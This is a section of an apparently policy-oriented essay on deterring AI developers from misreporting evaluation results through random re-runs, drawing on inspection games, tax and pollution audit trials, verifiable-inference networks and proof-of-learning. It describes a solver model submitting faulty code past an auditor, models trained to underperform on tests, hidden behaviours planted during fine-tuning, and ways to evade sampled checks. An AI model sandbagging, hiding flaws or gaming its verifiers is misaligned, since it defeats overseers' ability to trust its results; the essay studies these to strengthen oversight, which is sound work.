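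This only weakly supports keeping the re-run rate secret. A secret rate deters developers that overestimate it but encourages misreporting by those that underestimate it, and the guesses in Friehe and colleagues' experiment show how large such errors can be. Secrecy also makes it easy for the checker to stop re-running evaluations without anyone noticing. A checker could publish a minimum rate and keep any additional re-runs secret, which would preserve some uncertainty without weakening its commitment.

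### A solver and an auditor trained together

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, a 2026 study from Princeton University, sets up an inspection game between two AI models. A *solver* answers questions, and an *auditor* decides whether to check each answer. Training makes actions that earn a high reward more likely.

In the simplest version, audits are always accurate. The solver receives a reward *r*_A unless an audit exposes a bad answer, in which case it receives the lower amount *r*_M. A bad answer also brings an extra benefit Ω, because ordinary training can favour answers that merely sound right. The auditor gains *r*_catch for exposing a bad answer, loses *r*_fp for auditing a good one, and pays *r*_audit for every audit. At the mixed equilibrium:

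share of good answers = (*r*_catch − *r*_audit) / (*r*_catch + *r*_fp)

audit rate = Ω / (*r*_A − *r*_M)

This is the earlier inspection game in different notation. Ω corresponds to the gain *G*, and *r*_A − *r*_M to the penalty *F* when the offender keeps its gain. If Ω is 10 and the penalty is 40, the audit rate is 25%. If catching a bad answer is worth 20, an audit costs 1 and there is no extra loss for auditing a good answer, 5% of answers are bad. As in Tsebelis's game, the penalty affects only the audit rate.

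Models that learn gradually may never settle at this equilibrium. Suppose the auditor starts by auditing more often than the equilibrium rate. Training then improves the solver's answers until audits reduce the auditor's payoff. The auditor cuts back, but the solver keeps improving until the audit rate falls to its equilibrium level. The answers are then so good that the auditor keeps cutting back, and with audits below the equilibrium rate, the solver gets worse. Audits eventually become worthwhile again, and the cycle repeats. In the simplest form of gradual learning, the audit rate and the quality of the answers circle the equilibrium without getting any closer to it.

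The researchers therefore added a controller that changes the rewards during training to keep the models in a state where answers are good and audits are rare. Fixed rewards can't sustain that state, because the solver gains from bad answers once audits stop.

The experiment used programming problems and Qwen2.5-Coder, a model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The solver wrote a program or declined to answer. The auditor then either wrote a test that it expected the program to fail or accepted the program. After each of 80 training cycles, the controller chose among eight sets of rewards, favouring those that had worked well but still trying those whose results were uncertain. It scored a correct program at 1, a detected bug at 0.5, declining to answer at 0.1 and an undetected bug at −1.

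The study defines a hallucination as an incorrect program submitted as an answer. With the controller, the share of problems that ended in a hallucination fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. The final share was 59.8% and 60.8% under two sets of fixed rewards, and 62.2% when the researchers trained the solver without an auditor. The controller's final share was 52% lower than the best of these alternatives.

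Some of the improvement came from the solver declining to answer. On a separate set of 400 problems, the solver trained with the controller hallucinated on 56.8%, compared with 84.0% for one of the fixed-reward versions, but it also solved fewer problems. The researchers trained each version only once, so some of the difference may be due to chance. The fixed-reward versions stayed close to where they started and didn't visibly cycle, so the case that fixed rewards are unstable rests mainly on the algebra.

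The experiment tests *trained policies*, which are patterns of behaviour that a model has learned in training. In the paper, a model's "incentive" means only that training makes the behaviour more likely. A developer is not trained this way. It files a few reports a year and can think ahead about the consequences of lying. It also knows when a report is false, whereas the solver may submit a faulty program without any sign that it is wrong. The controller adjusted penalties after every batch of reports, which a legislature cannot do.

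The results also don't show how an AI agent would behave if a developer told it about a re-run scheme and asked it to write the report. Zhang and colleagues' language models adapted much less when they had only a description of the audit rule.

### From volunteers to companies

The tax experiments involve very small stakes. The average income in Alm and Malézieux's data was €3.61, and 91% of the participants were students. Earlier work they cite found that students lie more than other people in simple laboratory games, and that raising the stakes in those games doesn't change the average amount of lying. But none of these games had stakes close to the value of a model launch.

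We also don't know whether the extra honesty of volunteers would carry over to companies. A volunteer who lies does so alone and keeps the money. In a company, executives may benefit from a false score that someone else produced, which could make lying easier. But several employees may have to keep quiet about it, and any of them could report it. A checker should therefore base its re-run rate on the deterrence condition and not lower the rate on the assumption that people will be more honest than the condition requires.

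The experiments also left out disputes over findings and competition. In Leipzig, an inspection always revealed a theft, and the thief couldn't appeal. A developer would dispute the harness, the tolerance and the checker's authority, all of which could lower the detection power *d*. A thief also earned 5 points whether or not others were stealing. A developer that suspects its rivals of inflating their scores may fear losing customers if it reports honestly, so its gain from misreporting could grow as misreporting spreads.

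Companies will probably misjudge probabilities less than students do, because a developer with a lot at stake can pay someone to count past re-runs and estimate the chance of another. The bomb-crater effect is therefore probably weaker for companies, provided the checker publishes enough information for developers to count re-runs.

Inspectors' slow response seems more likely to carry over. Volunteers in Leipzig learned after every round whether their target had stolen, and still adjusted too little. A checker learns only about the reports it re-runs and misses some of the false ones, so it will probably adjust even more slowly to a higher penalty. In the meantime, the higher penalty should deter more misreporting.

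## Field evidence from audits of taxes, public spending and pollution readings

Several governments have let economists randomly vary audits of companies, taxpayers and officials, who have more to lose than volunteers in laboratory experiments. The trial most similar to re-running AI evaluations took place in Gujarat, India, where engineers repeated a fifth of the pollution measurements that private auditors had reported.

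### Repeat measurements in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports the results to the state regulator. Each plant chooses and pays its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that this arrangement produced unreliable reports. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a full set of measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors therefore probably did not take all the readings they reported.

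Auditors reported particle levels in boiler smoke between 75% and 100% of the legal limit at 73% of plants, and above the limit at only 7%. When engineers repeated the measurements, they found 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. They may have chosen figures just below the limit because a very clean result would have attracted attention. This supports re-running AI results close to a safety threshold more often, although these auditors didn't know that engineers might repeat their measurements and so had little reason to move their figures further from the limit.

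These readings come from plants that kept the old system, near the end of a two-year trial that Duflo and colleagues ran with the regulator. The researchers had randomly chosen about half of 473 plants for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the measurements.
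- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings. Auditors knew this rate, but the engineers came unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

False reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from better firms joining it. Some misreporting continued, as auditors in the new system still placed 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings.

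Plants also cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, although a few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this drop. Capping the most extreme readings lowered the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where emissions exceeded the limit by less than half, but in more than 70% of cases where they were over ten times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an accurate report. Accurate scores on dangerous-capability tests may likewise leave developers' behaviour unchanged unless a high score has serious consequences.

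### Why the trial can't isolate the repeat measurements

Every plant in the new system received the whole package, and 473 plants were too few to test each part separately. The parts also depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, despite the repeat measurements. Without repeat measurements, auditors could accept the higher pay and report as before.

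Weaker evidence suggests that the repeat measurements and the accuracy pay both mattered. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, interrupting a downward trend. Under the old system, auditors who had recently had an unexpected repeat measurement reported more accurately for other plants.

The accuracy pay was too small to explain the results alone. Travelling to a plant and measuring its emissions properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per plant and the most accurate half received 52,500. An auditor who invented every reading and was sure to end up in the bottom quarter would therefore have saved about 26,000 rupees per plant and lost at most 17,500 in pay. Auditors must have had another reason to be honest, perhaps the fear of losing their licence or future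 assignments. The penalty *F* in the deterrence condition should include such losses, which may be larger than the official fine.

When auditors are ranked against one another, a quarter of them receive the lowest pay even if all of them measure honestly, because emissions change from day to day and someone's readings will match worst. For a checker, that would amount to a high false-alarm rate *a*, which a fixed tolerance avoids.

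The 20% rate doesn't carry over directly to AI evaluations. If each visit has an independent 20% chance of a repeat measurement, an auditor who invents the readings from ten visits has an 89% chance of at least one repeat, but a developer who reports a single valuable false result faces only a 20% chance of a re-run.

Most developers also report their own results, acting as both the plant and its auditor, so there is no separate auditor to assign. A re-run scheme for these reports would have to rely on repeat tests and penalties, whose separate effect the trial couldn't measure. The full package suits outside organisations that evaluate models under contract with developers. A central fund could pay them, a lottery could assign them to developers, and a second team could repeat some of their tests.

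### Telling taxpayers that an audit is certain

In January 1995, Minnesota's revenue commissioner wrote to tell 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers that the state would closely examine the returns they were about to file and might review earlier years if it found irregularities. *The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment* (Coleman, 1996) reports that those with incomes up to $100,000 then declared an average of $1,131 more income than a comparison group and paid $87 more in state tax. The sample deliberately included many people likely to evade. Coleman estimated that the letter would have raised reported income by $573 and tax by $41 in the general population, though these smaller figures could be due to chance.

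The effect was largest for people with business or farm income who paid some of their tax in instalments because no employer had withheld it. They reported about $2,000 more income, and their tax rose by almost 10%. *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit*, by three economists who had advised the state on the experiment, also found a much stronger effect among people with more opportunity to evade. Taxpayers whose previous return the state had corrected also paid more after receiving the letter.

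People with incomes above $100,000 reacted differently. Coleman described their response as mixed, with little net effect on tax, but the three economists' earlier paper, *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance* (Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod, 1998), found that high earners' reported income fell sharply relative to the comparison group. The evidence is thin because Coleman's analysis covered only 582 high earners across both groups and their incomes varied enormously from year to year. A statistical test less sensitive to extreme values did find a negative effect.

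Blumenthal and colleagues suggest that high earners treat an audit as a negotiation. Such a taxpayer may report a low figure and let the auditor argue it upwards. Large AI developers have lawyers and technical experts, so they probably resemble these taxpayers more than they resemble small businesses. In the running example (*G* = 10, *F* = 40, *d* = 0.5, and exposure forfeits the gain), negotiating the penalty down to 20 would raise the required re-run rate from 0.40 to 0.67. A checker can limit bargaining by fixing the tolerance and the penalty in advance and judging the developer on its original report, whatever it concedes later.

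A larger trial in Denmark shows where the threat of an audit is useful. *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, published in 2011 by Henrik Kleven and colleagues, followed more than 40,000 taxpayers. The tax agency thoroughly audited half and did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

Danish taxpayers evaded almost no tax on income that employers or banks had reported to the tax agency. Earlier audits and letters threatening an audit raised the income that people reported themselves, but had no effect on income that others reported for them. If customers and rivals already test a model on a public benchmark, its score resembles income reported by an employer, and official re-runs may add little. They should add more for private tests, where the checker has no other source of information.

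### Certain audits of public spending

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Before construction, officials in a random group of villages learned that their project's chance of a government audit had risen from about 4% to 100%. After construction, engineers dug samples from the roads and surveyed prices and wages to estimate the true cost, then compared it with the officials' accounts. Olken also built four short test roads to measure how much sand and rock builders lose without any theft.

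Making audits certain reduced missing spending by about 8 percentage points, from 28% to a little under 20%. The engineers took their measurements before the final audits, and villages that had an extra audit during construction did no better than the others. The threat of an audit therefore seems to have caused the reduction, rather than corrections ordered by auditors.

Almost a fifth of the money was still missing even though an audit was certain (*q* = 1). Certain audits fail to deter theft if they detect too little of it or if exposed officials lose too little, and both were probably true here. Auditors reported a problem in 90% of villages, but most of the problems were missing receipts or faulty procedures, which didn't prove theft. Village officials were rarely prosecuted. If auditors can prove theft only one time in ten, an exposed official has to lose ten times the amount stolen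 for audits to deter the theft.

Elections gave some officials more to lose from exposure. Olken's estimates suggest that guaranteed audits reduced missing spending to about 6% where the village head faced re-election within two years.

A checker of AI evaluations could have the same difficulty as the Indonesian auditors. It might find incomplete logs or an undocumented harness behind most reports without proving that any score was false. Making poor record-keeping punishable in itself would help, because the checker could then penalise a developer without proving intent to deceive.

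Olken also tried to involve more villagers in monitoring. Sending hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending raised attendance by about 40% and reduced missing wages, but had no clear effect on total missing spending. Workers have a strong interest in being paid, while each villager has little reason to investigate a thin layer of gravel. Public scrutiny of AI results may have similar gaps, since customers care more about a model's usefulness at work than about its score on a bioweapons test.

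A trial in Brazil tested a smaller increase in the chance of an audit, which is more relevant to a checker that can't re-run every evaluation. The federal audit agency temporarily raised some municipalities' annual chance of an audit by about 20 percentage points. Yves Zamboni and Stephan Litschig found that this reduced the share of irregular purchases by about 15 percentage points. They found no evidence that the higher audit risk improved health services or compliance with the rules of a cash-transfer programme. The size of the effect can't be compared directly with Olken's result from Indonesia, because Zamboni and Litschig counted irregular purchases and Olken estimated missing money.

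### How long an audit keeps people honest

If one re-run kept a developer honest for years, the checker could do fewer re-runs. In a 2023 study, Arun Advani, William Elming and Jonathan Shaw used a British programme of random audits covering more than 53,000 tax returns. Audits raised reported tax for at least five years afterwards, though the effect shrank over time, and shrank faster for types of income that vary a lot from year to year. Only people whose audits had uncovered errors changed what they reported.

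The researchers concluded that an audit gives the tax agency information that makes it harder for the taxpayer to lie later. If an audit uncovers rent from a second home, the owner can't easily leave it out the following year. Re-running an AI evaluation reveals less about later reports, because a developer's next model should score differently from its last. The effect of one re-run will therefore probably fade sooner than that of a tax audit.

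In *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance*, Kasper and Alm ran a laboratory experiment that varied the share of undeclared income an audit uncovered. People became more honest after effective audits and less honest after ineffective ones. A developer whose false report passes a re-run may likewise lower its estimate of *d*, making it harder to deter the next time. A checker with a small budget should therefore be wary of many superficial re-runs.

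### Checks on a published schedule

Many air-quality monitors in the US record particle pollution only one day in six, on a public schedule. In 2021, the economist Eric Zou used satellite data to find that particle pollution in monitored areas was about 1.6% higher on days when the monitors were off. The difference came from lower pollution on monitoring days, especially when an area was in danger of breaking the legal standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on those days, which suggests that local governments helped organise the reductions.

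The average monitoring rate was one in six, but polluters knew that *q* was 100% on one day and zero on the next five. The difference in air quality was small, perhaps because weather and ordinary traffic affect pollution whether or not it is being monitored. A developer has much more control over its own model than polluters have over air quality, so it could respond more strongly to a known date.

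Gujarat's auditors also arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could have run its filters only on the day of the visit. Even an honest auditor would then have reported a lower reading than was usual for the plant. Unannounced visits can reveal this tactic, while a repeat measurement on another agreed date might not.

### Misreporting that moves to unchecked items

In Ecuador, the tax authority notified firms when their declared revenue was lower than other records implied. Paul Carrillo, Dina Pomeranz and Monica Singhal reported in 2017 that firms then raised their declared revenue, matching the authority's figure if they knew it. But they also raised their declared costs by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue. The tax is on profit, so the notices brought in very little money.

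Indonesian officials also tended to falsify items that were hard to check. They exaggerated the quantities of building materials but reported the prices accurately, since anyone can find out what gravel costs. When audits became certain, officials' relatives got more of the project jobs, which the auditors didn't examine. Olken treats this as only suggestive evidence that one kind of corruption replaced another, because officials may have had other reasons to hire relatives.

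A developer that can't safely inflate its benchmark scores might exaggerate a claim that is harder to repeat, such as the result of a long trial with human users. Suppose the benchmark lie is worth 10, the other lie is worth 9.6, and the developer needs only one of them. It will switch to the other lie once the expected penalty for the benchmark lie exceeds 0.4. In the running example, this happens at a re-run rate of only 1.6%, whereas making honesty better than the benchmark lie takes a rate of 40%.

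Here, the checker could find no false scores and wrongly conclude that developers had become honest. The gain *G* that matters for honesty is the benefit of misreporting over telling the truth, but a developer keeps lying about a particular item only because that lie is better than the next-best one. The checker's lottery should therefore include claims that are expensive to verify, even if it can afford to examine only a few.

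### Applying the results to a few large AI developers

The field studies average over hundreds or thousands of cases, but only a few companies build the most advanced AI models. Suppose ten developers file one report each, and re-runs reduce the chance of a false report from 29% to 6%, the same drop as in Gujarat. If five developers face re-runs and five don't, the re-run group will have at least as many false reports as the other group nearly three times in ten. A checker could instead vary the re-run rate among each developer's results. But if developers shifted their misreporting to the lightly checked results, the comparison would make re-runs look more effective than they are.

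The organisations in these studies were also much smaller than a leading AI developer. The plants in Gujarat had invested less than about $2 million each, and the average Indonesian village project cost about $9,000. A leading AI developer can gain far more from a false report and spend far more on disputing a penalty.

A developer may also doubt that a government would use its strongest powers. In the year before the trial, Gujarat's regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of the plants studied. A government would find it harder to shut down an AI company whose services its own agencies use. *F* should reflect the penalty the developer expects, which may be far below the legal maximum.

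Another risk is that auditors grow close to the people they audit and collude with them. Duflo and colleagues warn that this might eventually have happened with the engineers in Gujarat, and a two-year trial could easily miss it. The risk seems greater in AI, where a few developers and a few expert evaluators deal with each other repeatedly and often recruit from the same pool.

Because there are so few developers, a checker may be able to re-run every result that decides whether a new model needs extra safeguards, whereas no tax agency could audit every return. Deterrence would then depend on whether the re-runs can expose a false result and whether the consequences for the developer are serious enough.

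## Networks that already re-run AI computations at random

Some online networks pay strangers to run AI models. The network passes a customer's question to a provider, which is supposed to answer it with the model the customer asked for. The provider could save money by running a smaller model, and the customer often wouldn't notice. To deter this, the network uses a form of inspection game in which software does the checking. Each provider posts a deposit, and others repeat a random share of the computations. If the results disagree, the cheating provider loses some or all of its deposit, a penalty called *slashing*.

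### Proof of Sampling

In *Proof of Sampling*, Zhang and Wang (2024) work out how often such a network has to check and describe a protocol for AI models. They are concerned that a customer could ask for Llama2-70B, which has 70 billion parameters, and get an answer from the 13-billion-parameter version.

1. The customer sends a question to a randomly selected provider.
2. The provider returns a signed answer.
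3. With a fixed probability *q*, the protocol picks a second provider at random, and the customer sends it the same question. Otherwise the first provider collects its fee.
4. The customer compares the two answers. If they match, both providers collect the fee and the customer gets a discount.
5. If they differ, the whole network votes on who was at fault, and a two-thirds majority decides. A dishonest provider loses its deposit.

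Zhang and Wang assume that two answers match only if both providers were honest or they colluded, and that every provider would rather earn its fee than lose its deposit. They also assume that a cheat controls at most a share *r* of the network. Cheating saves the computing cost *C*. With probability *q*(1 − *r*), a provider outside the cheat's group checks the answer, and the cheat loses the fee *R* and the deposit *S*. Honesty is therefore the better choice when

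*q* > *C* / ((1 − *r*)(*R* + *S*))

This is the deterrence condition with *C* as the gain, *R* + *S* as the penalty and 1 − *r* as the detection power.

Suppose an answer costs 1 cent to compute, the fee is 1.2 cents, the deposit is $1 and a tenth of the network colludes. The protocol then has to check more than 1/(0.9 × 101.2), or about 1.1%, of answers. Without the deposit, it would have to check about 93%. The formula overstates the rate needed if a cheating provider runs a smaller model, because the provider still pays for some computing.

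According to Zhang and Wang, most existing decentralised systems have a mixed equilibrium in which some cheating goes undetected, as in the earlier game without commitment. Their protocol avoids this because the software fixes *q* in advance and pays the second provider whether or not that provider finds fraud.

The second provider also has to produce its own answer. If it only had to approve the first one, it could skip the computation and would nearly always be right. Staff who re-run an AI evaluation have the same temptation to skip the work if they already know the reported score, so they should file their own score before they see the developer's.

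### When each penalty takes only part of the deposit

Many networks take only a fraction of a provider's deposit each time they catch it cheating. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, show that a rule that deters cheating in a single round can then fail to deter it over many rounds.

Suppose a provider saves 1 each time it cheats, the network checks 1% of answers, and each detection costs the provider 20% of its remaining deposit. With a deposit of 500, the expected penalty for the first cheat is 0.01 × 0.2 × 500 = 1, which equals the saving. Cheating becomes profitable after the first detection, because the deposit falls to 400 and the expected penalty to 0.8. After a second detection, the expected penalty is 0.64.

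Let Δ be the saving, α the fraction of the deposit taken, and δ the weight that the provider puts on the next round relative to this one. The one-round condition is *q*α*S* ≥ Δ. The corrected condition is

*q*α*S* ≥ Δ(1 + δ*q*α / (1 − δ))

At δ = 0.95, the bracket in this example equals 1.038, so the deposit must be 519 instead of 500. Dividing both sides by *q*α makes the reason clearer:

*S* ≥ Δ/(*q*α) + Δδ/(1 − δ)

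The first term is the deposit that the one-round condition requires. The second is the discounted value of cheating in every later round. The deposit must cover both because total penalties cannot exceed it. If the provider expects to stay longer and δ is 0.99, the required deposit rises to 599.

Shang and colleagues applied their model to three networks. At δ = 0.95, they estimate that a provider that always cheated would earn 5.4–8.2% more than an honest one on EigenAI, 2.6–3.9% more on VeriLLM and 1.5–2.5% more on Sertn. They calculated these profits from the networks' published rules and the price differences between models, and did not observe anyone cheating.

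The estimates look too high. The paper gives check rates of up to 1%, slashing fractions of up to 25% and savings of up to 40% of the fee. With those values, its own formula gives a profit of at most 1.8%, and only if the deposit barely passes the one-round test. The paper also reports typical deposits of 1,000 to 10,000 times the fee for one query. With deposits that large, a provider that always cheated would lose money at δ = 0.95.

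The problem could still affect busy providers. Shang and colleagues treat a day as one round, but the networks check individual queries. In the example, a provider that cheated on 100 queries a day could expect discounted future savings of about 1,950, so its deposit would have to be about 2,450. But the network would catch this provider about once a day. If it expelled providers whose deposits had fallen below a tenth of the original amount, this one would be out in about 11 days.

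Shang and colleagues propose three changes:

- The network keeps a suspicion score for each provider, based on signs such as response times and unusual patterns in its answers, and checks suspicious providers more often.
- The fraction of the deposit taken depends on the provider's record, as in the record-dependent schemes for polluters.
- The deposit stays at risk for a fixed period after a provider asks to withdraw it, so a provider can't cheat heavily and leave.

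In simulations with deliberately weak basic penalties, the full scheme cut the profit from cheating at a steady rate by 54% and the profit from cheating and then leaving by 31%. With a basic penalty of 30% of the deposit, neither was profitable. The proof covers only providers that cheat at a steady rate. The scheme also relies on cheaper models behaving noticeably differently from the ones they replace. Tests on nine pairs of open models support this assumption, and the signal was generally stronger when the cheaper model saved more.

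Taking the whole deposit at the first detection would be simpler. In the simulations it made every kind of cheating heavily unprofitable, since the provider also lost its future earnings. The networks avoid it because re-runs sometimes give different results by accident even when everyone is honest, and an honest provider would then lose everything. They could instead make providers restore the full deposit after each loss. The expected penalty would then stay constant, and the one-round condition would be enough.

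### How EigenAI and VeriLLM make two runs agree

EigenAI removes the random variation between honest runs by fixing the model, the software versions, the type of graphics chip and the random seed for each request (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, *EigenAI*, 2026). The software also adds numbers in the same order every time, so rounding errors repeat exactly. In 10,000 runs on two machines with Nvidia H100 chips, every result matched to the last bit, but no results matched between an H100 and an older A100. The comparison included the probabilities behind each word, so tiny rounding differences were enough to cause a mismatch even where the text might have been the same. Checkers therefore have to use the same type of chip as the provider.

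With exact agreement, a re-run exposes any changed result and never flags an honest provider. But EigenAI doesn't fix the probability of a re-run that can lead to a penalty. Its random "light audits" carry no penalty, and a provider loses its deposit only if someone files a formal challenge and a committee finds a mismatch. Deterrence therefore depends on whether anyone finds it worthwhile to check results. Alves and colleagues suggest using usage fees to fund small bounties for light audits, which would help.

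VeriLLM allows for small differences instead, so its providers can use different hardware. The checker compares some of the numbers it computes inside the model with the provider's, using a tolerance based on tests with real hardware. A language model normally writes its answer one token at a time, but the checker already has the full answer and can process it in a single pass. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) estimate in *VeriLLM* that checking takes about 1% of the original computation.

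Checkers have to submit some of these internal numbers themselves, so they can't just approve every answer. Providers also take turns as checkers and can't tell which job they are doing, which makes it hard for them to be honest only during checks. VeriLLM delays withdrawals, like the scheme Shang and colleagues propose.

A checker with access to a developer's model could use the same method on logged test answers. This would confirm that the stated model could have produced those answers, without the random variation of a fresh run. It would not catch a developer that ran the test ten times and filed only the best set of logs.

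### Re-running parts of a training run

Training a large model costs far more than answering a question, so proposals for checking training rely on samples. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a way for governments to enforce rules on large training runs. AI chips save snapshots of the model at random moments, and the developer keeps a record of the data, settings and intermediate versions. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and test whether the recorded training would have produced the snapshots. Repeating the whole run would be unworkable because it would cost as much as the original, reveal trade secrets and probably not give exactly the same result.

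Larger runs use more chips and are easier to catch. Shavit calculates that, for a developer with 100,000 H100 chips, inspectors would need to check about 24,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run the size of GPT-3 within 30 days. Catching a run 400 times larger would take only 60 inspections a year. Nuclear inspectors can likewise catch a state more easily when it has to empty many containers.

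The idea of repeating parts of a training run comes from *proof-of-learning*, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021. *SEDULity* (Cao, Doger and Ulukus, 2025) recounts its history. In the original version, the checker repeated the steps that had changed the model most. Other researchers then found a way to forge a valid record with much less work than honest training takes. A later version picks the stages to repeat at random and sets payments so that a trainer loses money by skipping any stage.

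Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, tested random selection on small models. If a trainer fabricates a share *s* of a training run's segments and the checker repeats *k* segments chosen at random, the run passes with probability at most (1 − *s*)^*k*. When 10% of the run is fabricated, repeating 10 segments leaves at most a 35% chance of passing, and repeating 29 cuts it to below 5%. In the experiments with 10 repeated segments, between 31% and 49% of such runs passed, depending on the model type. Unlucky draws explain most of the excess over 35%.

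The formula fails if the trainer sees the draws before committing to the whole run. When the checker reveals them during training, the trainer can count them and safely fabricate everything after the last one. Similarly, the developer in Dresher's game waited until the only re-run was over before misreporting. Nguyen and colleagues suggest a separate lottery for each segment, which also solved the problem in Dresher's game.

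Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, study a company that pays an outside provider to adapt a model to its needs. A committee repeats random stretches of the training and compares the results, with a tolerance for differences between chips. Their deterrence condition includes false alarms and any private benefit from tampering, such as planting a hidden behaviour in the model. They calculated the deposit that would deter cheating in one training job:

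| Share of training checked | Required deposit | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2,436 | 3% |
| 5% | $493 | 14% |
| 10% | $256 | 28% |
| 15% | $181 | 42% |

The deposit falls almost in proportion as the checks increase, as the deterrence condition predicts. Su and colleagues recommend checking 5% or 10%.

International agreements would need checks on evaluations as well as training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate tasks, since a state could describe a model's training truthfully and still misreport its test results. For training, the paper combines random partial re-runs with rules that make records harder to fake, such as a random order for the training data. It lists detecting data and code designed to fool partial re-runs as an open problem.

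### Applying the same method to developers' reports

In these networks the gain from cheating is usually small. A provider that runs a cheaper model saves at most the cost of the computation, so a $1 deposit can be about 100 times the gain. By contrast, a false evaluation report may be worth $10 million to a developer. If a re-run has a 50% chance of detecting a false report, and a developer who is caught loses the gain, re-running 1% of evaluations would deter misreporting only if the penalty were at least about $2 billion.

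Alves and colleagues suggest using EigenAI to settle prediction markets, where people bet on future events. A provider that had bet on the outcome could gain far more from a false answer than an honest one would cost to compute, so a deposit based only on computing costs would be too small to deter cheating.

Re-runs of evaluations are also less exact than re-runs in these networks. Zhang and Wang assume that everyone in the network has the model and that two honest runs agree. Neither assumption usually holds for a developer's evaluation. A developer could record its software versions, chip type and random seeds, as EigenAI does, but results could still differ if the evaluation uses a website that changes between runs.

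A deposit would be easier to copy. Suppose a developer paid $40 million into *escrow* (an account held by a third party) when it filed its report, and got the money back after the checker finished its re-runs. The checker wouldn't have to sue for the penalty or worry that a start-up had already spent its money.

Honest developers would also have to find the money. At an interest rate of 5%, locking up $40 million for six months costs $1 million, and a small company might be unable to raise it. Customers could instead hold back part of their payment until the re-runs were finished. The developer would then keep less of its gain if the checker exposed a false report.

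The networks can confiscate deposits quickly because their comparisons are nearly exact. Re-runs of evaluations sometimes flag honest reports, so the escrow holder should wait for the result of any appeal before paying out the deposit. A developer that has lost part of its deposit should have to restore the full amount before filing another report.

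## What a re-run of an AI evaluation can detect

Networks that sell AI computation mainly have to catch providers who run a cheaper model than the customer paid for. A developer that reports test results has more ways to mislead, some without reporting a false number. It can publish only the tests its model did well on, or put little effort into testing for a dangerous skill. Repeating the published test exactly will not detect either practice, because it will produce the published score.

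### Which kinds of misreporting a re-run exposes

The table below sorts a developer's options by what a faithful re-run would show.

| What the developer does | What a faithful re-run shows | Detection power |
|---|---|---|
| Invents or alters a score | A different score | High if the change is larger than the noise |
| Tests a different model from the one it names, or hides part of the set-up | A different score, but only if the checker controls the model version and the settings | From near zero to high |
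| Uses a test whose answers the model saw in training | The same score | Near zero |
| Reports only its best tests | The same scores | Near zero |
| Makes a weak attempt to bring out a dangerous capability | The same low score | Near zero |
| Trains the model to underperform | The same low score | Near zero |
| Leaves out a bad result | Nothing, because there is no report to repeat | Zero |

Most of the options that a re-run would almost never detect are not misreporting in the strict sense, because the developer really did obtain the score. The developer can still gain as much from them as from a lie. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Audit Cards* that even a rigorous evaluation can mislead people if the developer reports it selectively.

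Suppose a model equals its rival overall but leads or trails it by about 3 points on a typical test. A developer that runs 20 such tests and publishes only the best five will show an average lead of about 3.6 points, even though every published score is accurate.

Scores can also be inflated unintentionally, when a model has seen a benchmark's answers in training. A re-run won't detect this, because the model will do just as well again. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-bench Verified because it was "increasingly contaminated" (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

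### Why a higher re-run rate doesn't help

For these options, the detection power *d* equals the false-alarm rate *a*. A tolerance that flags 5% of honest reports also flags 5% of true scores from hand-picked tests, so only the risk of forfeiting the gain deters the developer. The required re-run rate would be 1/0.05 = 20, but the maximum is 1.

Re-runs can still change which option a developer chooses. In the running example (*G* = 10, *F* = 40, *d* = 0.5, and a developer that is caught loses the gain), suppose a developer can either invent a score worth 10 or hand-pick tests for a gain of 6. Ignoring false alarms, inventing the score is worth 10 − 25*q*, where *q* is the re-run rate, and this falls below 6 once *q* passes 16%. At any higher rate, even 100%, the developer hand-picks its tests and the checker finds nothing wrong. Firms in Ecuador shifted in a similar way, declaring more revenue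 but also higher costs.

Customers probably gain from this switch, since they still learn something from a selected true score. For dangerous-capability tests, the switch could make matters worse. A developer that measures a high score and reports a low one has the true result in its files, where an employee or a court might find it. If the developer tests weakly instead, nobody knows what the model can do.

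To deter hand-picking as well at a re-run rate of 40%, the checker would need a check with at least a 33% chance of exposing it (6 / (0.4 × 46)). It would also need a rule against hand-picking, because otherwise it would have nothing to penalise.

### Published comparisons of developers' and outsiders' scores

Epoch AI compared eight companies' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, with its own runs of the same models. For Mistral's model, Epoch used an outside score that the company had endorsed. None of the gaps was statistically significant, and the largest was 2.8 points, for Llama 4 Maverick. The reported score was higher than Epoch's in six of the eight cases, but the average difference was only 0.7 points, which was not statistically significant either.

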